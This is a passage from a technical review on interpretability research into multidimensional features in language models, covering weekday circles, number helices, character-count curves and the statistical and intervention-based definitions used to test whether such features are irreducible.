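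Bhalla and colleagues tested the grouping step in Llama 3.1 8B. They took three SAE elements each for colours, days and temperatures and compared five measures of how closely the elements were related. Cosine similarity did not separate the nine elements into their three groups. The two measures that worked best were based on which elements are active together. One was the probability that an element is active when another is, and the other was a statistical model that estimates the direct influence between each pair after accounting for the rest.

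Nine elements are a small sample, and Engels and colleagues did find the weekdays in two models using cosine similarity. Still, the result supports their suspicion that the clustering may miss some features. If a feature's elements are split between groups, no cloud shows the whole feature, and neither index can detect it. Engels and colleagues suggested combining cosine similarity with a measure of how often two elements are active on the same tokens. A new search could group elements this way and score every cloud before anyone looks at the plots. This would test whether the indices can detect features that people have not already noticed.

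## Whether models compute with the whole feature

A feature can pass both tests without affecting the model's output. The indices S and M depend only on where the points lie, so a ring would score the same whether or not later layers use it. To test whether they do, researchers change an activation partway through a computation and see whether the output changes. Engels and colleagues did this for the circles of days and months.

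### Arithmetic with days and months

The models completed prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", and similar ones for months. Seven days with offsets of one to seven give 49 prompts, and twelve months with offsets of one to twelve give 144. An answer counted as correct if the right day or month scored higher than all the others.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
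|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 does no better than guessing on the modular arithmetic problems, although its circular features rank highly on the separability and mixture indices. A circular feature is therefore not enough to solve them. Mistral and Llama can solve much of the set, but both fail when the same problems are written in plain notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

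Of Mistral's 37 wrong answers, 30 are exactly one day or one month too early. These near misses suggest that Mistral uses a representation that places neighbouring days close together. The representation could be a circle, but a number line would also produce near misses.

### Replacing the circle

To test the circle itself, Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the word that names the starting day or month. For the weekdays, they proceeded as follows:

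1. Reduce the activations to their first five principal components.
2. Fit a linear probe that turns these five numbers into a point on a circle, with the days at equal steps.
3. Pick a different day and set the two circle coordinates to that day's position.
4. Replace the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts.
5. Let the model finish, and compare the scores of the old and new answers.

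For example, if the question is which day comes two days after Monday and the new day is Thursday, a successful intervention makes the model assign a higher probability to Saturday than to Wednesday. The averaging in the fourth step matters because a model may also store the day elsewhere in the activation, and this second copy could interfere with the change.

In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, changing the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last word of the prompt. Before those layers, the circle's two coordinates, out of 4,096, carry nearly all the information about the starting day that the models need for this task.

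Changing the circle usually worked better than swapping all five principal components, but the comparison is uneven. Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the activation when they changed the circle, but left it unchanged when they swapped the components, so it could still contain information about the original day. Averaging it out in both cases would have been fairer.

They also tried the plane that they had found in Mistral by grouping SAE elements. This experiment is more relevant to the two indices, which are meant for clouds found in this way. They fitted one circular probe to the five principal components at layer 8 and another within the SAE plane, then used both at layer 8 and at neighbouring layers. The table shows the average score of the old answer minus that of the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect:

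| Probe fitted at layer 8 | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Five principal components | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| SAE plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

These scores are logarithmic, so a difference of −2.58 makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the old one, −2.01 makes it about 7 times as probable, and 0.029 leaves the two almost equal. The SAE plane works slightly less well at layer 8 but still works two layers earlier, where the ordinary probe has no effect. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have found a "truer", or at least more robust, feature. A plausible reason is that the SAE was trained on a large body of general text, while the principal components came from 49 very similar prompts and may partly reflect details of layer 8.

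In another experiment, they moved the point to positions that no day normally occupies. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius and recorded the highest-scoring answer each time. They concluded that the angle encodes the day.

This is good evidence that Mistral uses both dimensions, but it doesn't show that the circle is indivisible. Suppose that each day had its own direction in the plane and that later layers chose the day whose direction best matched the point. The chosen day would again depend only on the angle. Seven one-dimensional features could therefore produce the same result if their directions formed a circle, as the directions of the months do in the toy network of Prieto and co-authors. The main interventions have the same limitation because they always change both coordinates together.

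### Where the addition happens

A model can read the starting day from a circle without finding the answer by moving around that circle. Small networks trained only on modular addition can move around a circle by representing numbers as angles and adding them, an approach known as the "clock" algorithm. Engels and colleagues thought Mistral might do something similar. They took the activations at the end of the prompt and subtracted everything the starting day and the offset could each explain alone. The answers then formed a very clear circle at layer 25.

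In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses a different method. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls the result surprising because researchers had expected the model to use its dedicated circles.

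The best evidence comes from copying part of the activation from one prompt to another. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied in the other direction, from six months after August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14. It also gave different answers for sums of 3 and 15. A circle of twelve months could not produce this difference, because both sums correspond to March and so have the same angle on it.

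Copying activations from month questions into addition questions gave the predicted number in just over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100. The model never responded with the name of a month. Even for month questions that it normally answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the copied activation produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of interventions. In those cases the model had added correctly and failed only when converting the sum to a month.

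Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. The researchers found the circle of days at the word naming the day throughout the network, but at the end of the prompt a circle of answers appeared only between layers 22 and 25, after the addition.

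These results are compatible with the earlier interventions. The circle could encode which day the prompt names, and the model could then convert that day into a number. Changing the circle would change the number and therefore the answer. The circle that Engels and colleagues found at layer 25 could result from converting the sum back into a day. This remains a guess for Mistral, because Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards.

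Mistral's errors are weak evidence that it doesn't rotate the weekday circle either. It failed on all seven prompts with an offset of seven days. These should be among the easiest problems for a model that rotates the circle, because a full turn returns the point to where it started. But Mistral may just avoid repeating a day from the prompt, and it made only one mistake on the twelve equivalent questions about months.

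### A definition based on interventions

Engels and colleagues considered defining irreducibility by what a model does with a feature. Take a set of prompts, and let x and x′ be the activations for any two of them. M stands for the rest of the model, and h extracts an answer from its output, such as the highest-scoring day. A projection P, which keeps only the part of an activation that lies in some subspace, defines a *representation space* if

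h(M((I − P)x + Px′)) = h(M(x′))

for every pair of prompts. In other words, copying only the part inside the subspace from one prompt to another is enough to copy the answer. The whole activation space always qualifies, so one looks for a *minimal* representation space, which has the fewest dimensions possible. If it has more than one, Engels and colleagues call it a multidimensional representation.

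Suppose a model reads the weekday from the angle in the plane, with Monday at (1, 0). If we copy only Thursday's first coordinate into Monday's point, the point moves to (−0.90, 0), exactly halfway between Thursday and Friday. Changing the axes does not help, because for any line through the origin, there are two days far from the line on opposite sides. Copying the coordinate along the line from one of these days to the other leaves the point on its original side. No single direction is enough, so the plane contains no smaller representation space.

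The published interventions don't quite test this definition. The formula leaves the rest of the activation as it was in the original prompt, while Engels and colleagues replaced it with its average. If the model also stored the day outside the circle, their intervention could work even though the circle doesn't meet the definition. The definition also requires the answer to change correctly for every pair of prompts, but they report an average effect.

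They then call a representation space *reducible* if it splits into two perpendicular representation spaces, with projections P₁ and P₂, such that

h(M(P₁x) + M(P₂x)) = h(M(P₁x + P₂x))

This means that running the rest of the model on each part separately and adding the outputs gives the same answer as running it on both parts together.

Taken literally, this condition adds nothing to minimality. Each part would be a representation space with fewer dimensions than the whole, so a minimal space can never be reducible. If the parts didn't have to be representation spaces and the rest of the model were purely linear, the equation would hold for every possible split, and even the circle of weekdays would be reducible. The definition would need some repair before anyone could use it as a test.

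Engels and colleagues designed it to match a concept from group theory. The shifts "one day later", "two days later" and so on form a group, because carrying out two of them in a row gives another shift. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For weekdays, we can represent a shift of k days by a rotation through k times 51.4 degrees. Such a representation is irreducible if no smaller subspace stays in place under all the matrices. A rotation by 51.4 degrees moves every line through the centre, so the plane is irreducible in this sense. (Engels and colleagues describe the alternative as splitting into a tensor product, but reducibility normally concerns direct sums, which fit their formula better.)

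A feature can be statistically separable but irreducible as a representation of a group. The four seasons are separable when placed at the corners of a square. Moving on by one season is a quarter turn, which leaves no line through the centre in place, so the seasons are irreducible as a representation of the group of these turns.

Engels and colleagues decided against the definition because it requires a particular set of prompts. The statistical conditions apply to any point cloud, so researchers can search for features without knowing which task might use them. But the search doesn't show whether any task uses the features it finds, which they list among the limitations of their work.

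### Continuity as a criterion

Chris Olah of Anthropic suggested continuity as a criterion. He thinks a collection of one-dimensional features could probably describe any multidimensional feature, but that a single multidimensional feature is the more natural description if the positions between the points have a meaning. He was "not at all confident" that any of the definitions in the same note would last.

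A continuous circle has a lower M than seven exact points, so filling the gaps between the points would make the week look less like a mixture, although the statistical definition doesn't require continuity. Engels and colleagues say that filling them would also strengthen their impression that the circle is a feature representing time.

Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral's circular representation of the days of the week is continuous, using short texts such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the seven days. The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the late version closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. They concluded that Mistral can place intermediate times at the expected points on the circle.

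These shifts are in the right direction, but that alone is little evidence of how far the points move or whether the model uses the movement. Gupta and colleagues examined both questions in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted the days by at most 6.3 degrees. If time of day filled the gaps between days, a time just before midnight would shift a day by almost half the distance to the next, or 22 to 30 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the days about as much as clock times did.

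Gupta and colleagues then asked the model to predict an hour, with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation for Wednesday halfway along the ring towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about one minute). An equally large change in a direction outside the ring, based on the difference between early and late times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model represents the time of day at that word, but seems to read it from a direction outside the ring.

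Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the ring at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28. The effect was small near each day and large in between, so a steady movement became a series of steps. The later activation was 3.7 times as sensitive to movement along the ring between the days as at them in Llama and 6.7 times in Mistral, but only 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. They interpret this as seven separate states, but acknowledge that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a natural state and that part of the pattern comes from the scores for the day names.

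Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, had found smooth changes in the same Llama model. They fitted a curve through the average activations for the seven answers. As they moved along it in 50 steps, the model's preferred answer passed through the days in order. Moving in a straight line between two days instead often made the answer jump to a non-adjacent day. Outputs along the curve also stayed closer to those the model normally produces, with an average deviation of 0.34, compared with 0.93 for the straight line.

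These experiments were run at layer 28 of 32, where little computation remains before the output. When Gupta and colleagues repeated them with the same prompts but changed the starting day at layer 2, the steps returned. The smoothness near the output may therefore occur just because the last few layers convert activations into probabilities fairly directly.

The jumps along the straight line are also hard to explain if the answer lies on a flat circle and the model reads it by angle. On such a circle, a straight path from Tuesday to Friday still passes through the angles for Wednesday and Thursday, which take up 29 per cent of the path's length. A one-hot code would produce a direct jump, because every point on the path between two corners is closer to one of them than to any other corner. By layer 28, each answer may have moved towards its own direction, which would make the feature more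 like a mixture. Computing M on the first six principal components at several layers could test this.

### Different verdicts on the same seven days

The definitions do not agree about the week:

| Criterion | Verdict on the seven weekdays |
|---|---|
| Strict statistical conditions | Reducible, like any finite set of points |
| Statistical indices | Among the best candidates in GPT-2, but no agreed cut-off |
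| Minimal representation space | Probably two-dimensional in Mistral's early layers |
| Group representation | Irreducible, if the model works by rotation |
| Continuity | Probably seven separate states |

Much of the disagreement arises because the criteria concern different things. A model can need two coordinates to identify a day, yet never use the points between the days and do its arithmetic elsewhere, as Llama 3.1 8B seems to do. Calling its weekday feature irreducible is reasonable if this means that neither coordinate reliably identifies the day without the other, but would be misleading if it suggested that the model adds days by rotating through them on a circle.

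The days of the week are also an awkward test of continuity. Language has names for the seven days but no common word for a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, so a model would gain little from representing the points in between. Gupta and colleagues make a similar point and suggest testing concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers are a better case, since they have many more values and models calculate with them constantly. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They described the activation for a number a by a line, on which position is proportional to a, together with pairs of coordinates

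cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, the points would form a helix, like a spiral staircase. The circle with period 10 depends only on the last digit, and the one with period 2 only on whether the number is even.

Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation of a number in GPT-J with the position that the helix formula predicts, and measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer. For addition, the formula raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the same number of principal components and 8.34 for the full original activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not work. Numbers left out of the fit fell in suitable places between the others, so this feature has some of the continuity that the weekdays lack. For multiplication by 1.5, however, the formula raised the score by only 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the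 principal components, so models probably represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

Measured by mutual information, the helix does not separate into its periods. We calculated this ourselves, assuming that all numbers from 0 to 99 are equally common. The parts with periods 2 and 5 share no information, because knowing whether a number is even does not help predict its remainder after division by 5. But the last digit determines both, so the circle with period 10 shares 1 bit with the part for period 2 and log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits with the circle for period 5. The line identifies the number completely, so it shares information with every other part.

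Llama 3.1 8B, at least, handles the parts of a number separately when it adds. Feucht and colleagues found that the 28 addition neurons they studied fall into groups, one for each period. Each group writes its result in directions perpendicular to those of the other groups. To add 18 and 4, for example, one group computes the remainder after division by 5 while another computes the last digit. Later layers combine the results. The parts are statistically dependent because they all describe the same number, so a feature can have a high S even when the model computes with its parts separately.

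### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a computation that needs several dimensions. It studies how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare this count with the usual line width, and determine whether the next word will fit.

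The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. Removing these dimensions greatly worsened predictions of line breaks but had little effect on predictions of other words. Replacing the position on the curve with that of a different count changed where the model broke the line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that, in a small transformer trained on the same kind of task, removing the corresponding subspace had no effect early in training and began to have one as the curve formed.

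The extra dimensions are useful because attention heads, the parts of a model that compare positions in a text, make comparisons by multiplying vectors. Imagine that a model stored the count c and the line width w as single numbers. Multiplying them gives cw, which simply grows with both and has no peak when the line is nearly full. Now suppose that it stores each as an angle on a circle. If an attention head rotates the count by a fixed angle d and takes the inner product with the width, the result is

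cos(w − c − d)

This is largest when the remaining space, w − c, equals d. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do essentially this with the six-dimensional curve. Several heads with different offsets together estimate the remaining space more precisely than any one could alone.

The comparison would fail if either coordinate of the circle were removed. But an inner product is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so the head handles the coordinates separately before adding the results. A model can therefore need every part of a feature without needing the feature to be indivisible. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the count can be described either as a position on a continuous curve or as ten discrete features that each respond to a range of counts. Both descriptions predict the line breaks, but the curve makes the rotation easier to see.

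## When statistical dependence and shared meaning disagree

The two conditions can misdescribe a concept even with perfect estimates of S and M. Statistical independence depends on how often values occur together, which may have little to do with whether they describe one thing.

### Latitude and longitude

Engels and colleagues use latitude and longitude as their example of a separable feature in natural language, and online notes such as *Geometry of Features Learned by Language Models* repeat the example. Latitude and longitude are separable for places spread evenly across a rectangular country, but the world's inhabited places do not fill a rectangle.

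Brilliant Maps' *Share Of The World Population In Each Quadrant* gives rounded figures for the four quarters of the globe. The last column shows what the shares would be if latitude and longitude were independent, given that 86 per cent of people live in the north and 82 per cent in the east:

| Quadrant | Share of population | Share if independent |
|---|---|---|
| North-east | 73% | 70.5% |
| North-west | 13% | 15.5% |
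| South-east | 9% | 11.5% |
| South-west | 5% | 2.5% |

The south-west has twice its expected share, but we calculate that the mutual information between the two coordinates is only 0.02 bits at this level of detail, which is close enough to zero to support the example. However, quadrants are a very coarse grid, and each contains both crowded land and empty ocean. According to the World Economic Forum's *These maps show how empty one half of the world is* (2016), more than 92 per cent of humanity lives in the half of the world centred on a typical point in much of Europe.

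A finer division can give a very different result. Suppose a list contains equally many places in Britain, Kenya and Japan, and treat each country as a compact cluster. Either coordinate alone identifies the country, so latitude and longitude share log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. For them to be independent, the list would need as many places at Kenya's latitude and Britain's longitude, a point in the Atlantic, as it has in each country. The best rotation gives two of the countries the same value on one axis and leaves 0.92 bits, as with the three breeds of dog, which is well above the cut-off of 0.5 bits.

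Using only three countries exaggerates the effect, since a realistic list covers many more. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, analysed 39,585 places worldwide and found that country accounts for 96 per cent of the variance in latitude and 97 per cent in longitude. These percentages do not determine the mutual information between latitude and longitude, because an evenly filled rectangle divided into many small countries would produce similar percentages with zero mutual information. But most combinations of latitude and longitude lie in the sea, so the coordinates of real places cannot be exactly independent.

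If we treat latitude and longitude as two features because they are independent, we would have to treat them as one feature for the globe and two for the rectangular country, even though their meanings are the same in both cases.

Conversely, independent quantities can form an irreducible feature because of how a model arranges them. If places were spread evenly over the whole globe, latitude and longitude would be exactly independent. But if a model represented each place by its position on a sphere in three dimensions, no rotation could separate the coordinates, because a point's height determines its distance from the vertical axis.

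It is also unclear how much of a map models have. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who compiled the list of places that Barenholtz used, recovered coordinates from Llama 2 models with linear probes. They warned that a model might have only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could then create a map that the model lacks by multiplying each country's direction by that country's latitude and adding up the results, which would put every town at the centre of its country.

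They tested this by leaving out one country at a time when training the probe. For the largest model, their error measure rose from 0.071 to 0.164, where chance is 0.5, which they considered weak evidence for a real spatial representation. Barenholtz left out whole continents instead, and every probe did worse than guessing the average position of the omitted places. Removing the part of Llama-2-7B's activations that a country label could linearly predict reduced the probe's R², the share of variance it explains, from 0.88 to at most 0.01. The remaining activations still ordered places within countries to some extent, with correlations of about 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

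The model's "map" may therefore mostly encode which country a place is in, with weaker information about its position within that country. If each country has its own direction, this part of the feature is a mixture, and the question of whether latitude and longitude are independent hardly applies to it.

### Common causes

Country is a common cause of latitude and longitude. A common cause can create statistical dependence between quantities with unrelated meanings, and sometimes no rotation can remove that dependence.

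Suppose a model represents how polite and how cheerful a text is along two perpendicular directions, with zero as neutral. Both quantities vary widely in private letters and stay near zero in instruction manuals. Within each genre they are independent and Gaussian, with equal variances. The letters form a large round cloud and the manuals a small one with the same centre. The combined cloud is round but not Gaussian, so by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem no rotation can make its two coordinates independent. Whitening does not help either, because the variance is already the same in every direction.

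A text's politeness is informative about its cheerfulness only through the genre, so the two cannot share more information than the genre contains, which is 1 bit when there are two equally common genres. The shared information approaches 1 bit when the letters vary far more than the manuals, because either value alone then almost always identifies the genre. Politeness and cheerfulness could therefore score up to twice the cut-off. A common cause with more possible values could produce a higher score.

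One remedy is to measure the mutual information separately within each genre and average the results, which gives zero here. But this requires knowing which cause to hold constant, and a large body of text has many candidates. Holding the wrong variable constant can also destroy the structure we are looking for. Among texts that all mention Monday, the coordinates of the weekday ring vary only by their scatter around Monday's position. If this scatter were round and Gaussian for every day, controlling for the day would make the ring look perfectly separable. We cannot tell from the statistics alone that genre is a nuisance variable and the day is the concept itself.

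### The same network on another corpus

A feature cloud depends on how often each value occurs in the text, so S and M can change when the text changes, even if the model stays the same.

Four equally common seasons at the corners of a square are separable. Now keep the points where they are, and make winter and summer more common than spring and autumn, as they might be in holiday brochures:

| Winter and summer, each | Spring and autumn, each | S | Share on the winter–summer line |
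|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 30% | 20% | 0.03 bits | 60% |
| 40% | 10% | 0.28 bits | 80% |
| 45% | 5% | 0.47 bits | 90% |
| 49% | 1% | 0.14 bits | 98% |

Let q be the combined share of spring and autumn, and let H(q) be the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability q. The coordinates share 1 − H(q) bits when the axes run parallel to the sides of the square, and H(q) bits when the axes run through the corners. S is the smaller of the two. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 bits when spring and autumn together make up about 11 per cent of mentions. As their share drops further, S falls and the cloud becomes almost a straight line.

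The network is the same in every row of the table, and a later layer could read the seasons the same way in all five cases. Yet the feature goes from separable to almost inseparable and back.

The model's training data is the most natural choice of corpus, because its frequencies helped shape the representation. But researchers often lack access to this data, and a feature that is rare in training may matter a lot in some application. They can instead weight every season equally. This works for concepts with a short list of values, but someone has to supply the list. It is harder for a map, because equal weight per square kilometre, per inhabitant and per mention would produce three different clouds. Anyone who compares S between two models should at least use the same texts for both.

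### One number on a curved line

Suppose a model represents how far a story has progressed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, as a point on a semicircle. A single number determines each point, but no rotation makes the two coordinates independent, and no straight line contains a positive share of the points. Under the strict conditions, this is therefore an irreducible two-dimensional feature.

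The conditions thus count the dimensions of the flat space that contains a feature, not its degrees of freedom. A position on the weekday ring also has only one degree of freedom, but the ring needs at least two dimensions because it can't be straightened into a line without cutting it or making some points coincide. A semicircle can be straightened this way, so it needs only one dimension even though it occupies two.

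The mixture index detects some of this difference. At ε = 0.1, we calculate that M is about 37 per cent for a semicircle and 30 per cent for three quarters of a circle, compared with 22 per cent for a full circle. However, a curve that bends more sharply or in more directions might not have a high score.

The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 appear to be a real case. Their cluster ranked 15th out of 1,000 in the search by Engels and co-authors, who presented it as a circle. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) scaled the cluster's points to the same length, plotted them in three dimensions and found a single curve, which they describe as a timeline. To measure positions along it, they connected each point to its ten nearest neighbours and followed the connections from 1900 onwards. This order matched the calendar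 with a rank correlation above 0.99. One of the best candidates for an irreducible multidimensional feature therefore seems to encode a single number, apart from its intensity.

Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues describe the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku as having an intrinsic dimension of 1, although its curve occupies six dimensions. Methods for estimating intrinsic dimension use distances between neighbouring points (*Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, 2026), whereas linear methods look for a flat space that contains all the points. Reporting an estimate of intrinsic dimension along with S and M would show that a feature is a curve, but would not distinguish a semicircle from a ring.

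Why would a model spend several dimensions on one number? Modell and colleagues suggest that it increases what later layers can compute with weighted sums. If a model stores a number z along a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with z. If it also stores z² in another direction, a later layer can compute

2cz − z²

which is largest when z equals c. A neuron can then respond to one particular value, such as the middle of a story. Gurnee and colleagues make a related argument about character counts: one dimension is not expressive enough, but a separate dimension for every count would be wasteful. They also found that a linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985, which shows that a number can be easy to read along one direction even when the model does not store it along a single line.

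This is a good reason to care about the dimensions that S and M count. The years are two-dimensional in the sense that a linear readout can obtain more than one useful quantity from them, but this doesn't mean that two things about a year can vary independently.

### Animals or attributes

In the cases so far, we assumed that a feature has one correct description. Interpretability researchers have debated a hypothetical model in which two descriptions are correct at once. This model recognises a thousand animals and has a direction for each, but all the directions lie in a fifty-dimensional space whose axes correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. "Elephant" is therefore both a single direction and a combination of fifty attribute values.

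Different parts of the model use different descriptions. A circuit that recalls facts about elephants reads the elephant direction, and a circuit that deals with allergies reads furriness. The model may also use the size direction for houses. If we describe the model in terms of animals, the elephant circuit has one connection, but the allergy circuit needs up to a thousand. If we describe it in terms of attributes, the allergy circuit becomes simple, but the elephant circuit needs fifty connections. We can't avoid the choice by adding the two descriptions together, because each already accounts for the entire activation.

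Applied strictly, the mixture condition separates the animals. If each text mentions one animal with varying intensity, each animal's points lie on a line that can be split off from the rest. The mixture index would probably not detect this. A 49-dimensional subspace can contain the lines of 49 animals, which make up 4.9 per cent of the cloud if all animals are equally common. A Gaussian cloud with no such lines scores higher, at 8 per cent for ε = 0.1.

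The separability condition identifies the attributes only if they vary independently, and among real animals they do not. Large animals, for example, are rarely the furriest. The result would also depend heavily on the precision of the data. If each animal had one exact point and no two were the same size, size alone would identify the animal and would share log₂ 1000, or about 10, bits of information with the other attributes. With noisier data, most planes through a fifty-dimensional cloud would look roughly Gaussian and have S close to zero, so a low S would not identify the attributes.

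One objection to the example is that the model has no real concept of an elephant. If "elephant" is only a sum of attributes, the model cannot represent an elephant with an arbitrary set of attributes, or distinguish it from a rabbit with the same ones. But the model can still add a "tiny" vector to the elephant vector, and the two would interfere only modestly, since random directions in fifty dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√50, or 0.14. More importantly, the elephant circuit exists whichever description we call fundamental, and it would be hard to recognise from a list of attributes.

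The objection is partly persuasive as a claim about concepts, but the reply seems right about computation. Both conditions test whether a feature splits, and in this model the useful answer depends on which circuit one wants to understand. The example is hypothetical, so it is unclear how common such cases are.

### Definitions that begin with the concept

In recent work, Modell and colleagues start from what a concept means and then ask how a model represents it. They define a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between each pair. Years form an interval, dates of the year form a circle, and a feature that is only present or absent is a single point. They assume the model maps these values to directions continuously and gives no two values the same direction. Under this assumption, an interval can become a curve that bends through many dimensions, but it cannot become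 a ring.

Modell and colleagues add a stronger assumption, that nearby values have more similar directions, and prove from it that distances along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept. In GPT-2, distances along the curve of years did not fit ordinary calendar distance, because recent years were too far apart. They did fit a scale based on log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, with a correlation of 0.99. Modell and colleagues chose this scale after seeing that the simpler one failed, so the result needs confirmation on other models.

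Modell's later paper, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), treats place as a single concept with two degrees of freedom, whether or not latitude and longitude are independent. Its Manifold Probe searches for all the functions of location that can be read linearly from a model's activations. In Llama-2-7B, the most readable function of location within the United States was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude. After a suitable rotation, many of the top 32 functions picked out individual states. The representation thus appears to be a sheet that bends through many dimensions, in which latitude and longitude have no special status.

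*How to track your tangent space* (2026) proposes to reconcile curved features with directions by placing linearly represented concepts on the tangent plane, the flat surface that best matches a curved one near a given point. A few neighbouring years could then lie along a direction even though the whole century does not.

These approaches handle the map and the timeline better than the statistical conditions do, but need information that S and M do not. Modell and colleagues had to propose a metric for each concept, and acknowledge that this would be difficult for something like emotions. The Manifold Probe needs the true value for every example, and may need tens of thousands of examples for the largest models. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* also uses labelled data. Its scores for most shapes hardly changed when the number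 of dimensions rose from two to ten, so they are less sensitive than S and M to the size of the enclosing space.

The best argument for the statistical conditions is that they need no labels, since nobody can propose a metric for a concept that nobody has identified. Engels and colleagues are also fairly cautious about what the conditions establish. They call their definitions "purely statistical" and write only that it is not "necessarily correct" to treat latitude and longitude as one feature. It would be reasonable to use S and M to choose candidates, then test a specific hypothesis about the meaning and shape of each one.

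A search without labels can also use criteria other than independence. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained networks whose units respond to weighted sums of squared projections. For a ring centred on the origin, such a unit can compute a² + b², where a and b are coordinates in the ring's plane. This sum is the same at every point on the ring and does not change when the axes rotate. The method found multidimensional structures in Qwen 3.5, including ones for years and for places in the United States. Each unit's geometry can be analysed directly from its weights. But a unit gives the same response to a point and its opposite, so it can locate the plane of a ring without distinguishing all the values on it. Researchers still have to decide whether the shape represents one concept or several.

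## What irreducible features do to sparse dictionaries

Each dictionary element in an SAE has one direction, so the SAE needs several elements to represent an irreducible two-dimensional feature. A dozen elements that respond to months may therefore be separate features or parts of a single feature.

### Superposition with planes

Elhage and colleagues described an activation as a sum of features with one direction each. Engels and colleagues replace each direction with a subspace:

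x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

According to the multidimensional superposition hypothesis, a model's activations are sums of terms Vᵢfᵢ, one for each feature, with far more features than dimensions. The vector fᵢ contains the values that feature i takes on an input, and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ are the directions in which the model stores them. A ring of weekdays, for example, has two values and two directions. Each feature is sparse, low-dimensional and irreducible. The features' subspaces are nearly perpendicular, meaning that the inner product of unit vectors from two different subspaces never exceeds some small number δ in absolute value.

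The first version of the hypothesis also required any set of features to be mutually independent on the inputs where all of them are active. Engels and colleagues later dropped this requirement. It was very strict, since politeness and cheerfulness would have to form one feature if both depended on genre. But without it, the hypothesis no longer rules out the one-dimensional description it was meant to replace. The weekday ring can be described as two one-dimensional features, cos θ and sin θ, with perpendicular directions. Each is irreducible because it has no coordinates to split, and together they satisfy every remaining condition. The independence requirement excluded this description because the two values depend strongly on each other.

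### How many planes fit

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Engels and colleagues prove that this is also true of nearly perpendicular subspaces, but they can guarantee far fewer of them. If the features have up to k dimensions, the exponent in the lower bound shrinks by a factor of about k².

The proof builds subspaces out of nearly perpendicular vectors. Pairing up a million directions whose cosines with one another are at most 0.05 gives half a million planes, but vectors in two different planes can have a cosine of up to 0.11. Lowering that limit to 0.05 requires starting with directions that are closer to perpendicular, and there are far fewer of those.

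Engels and colleagues infer that models would use higher-dimensional features only where necessary, and would give each as few dimensions as possible. This inference depends on the guarantee being close to the true maximum, and they acknowledge that the upper limit they prove is exponentially larger. Choosing the subspaces at random, a standard technique, gives a much better guarantee unless δ is very small. The exponent is then proportional to dδ², minus a term proportional to k. For planes in a space with thousands of dimensions, the subtracted term is negligible. Planes therefore probably use little of a model's capacity, and the pressure to avoid them may be weak.

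### Tiling a circle

If an SAE has only two elements to reconstruct a ring, both must be active on almost every point. If one were inactive on a positive share of the points, those points would lie on a straight line, and the feature would be a mixture.

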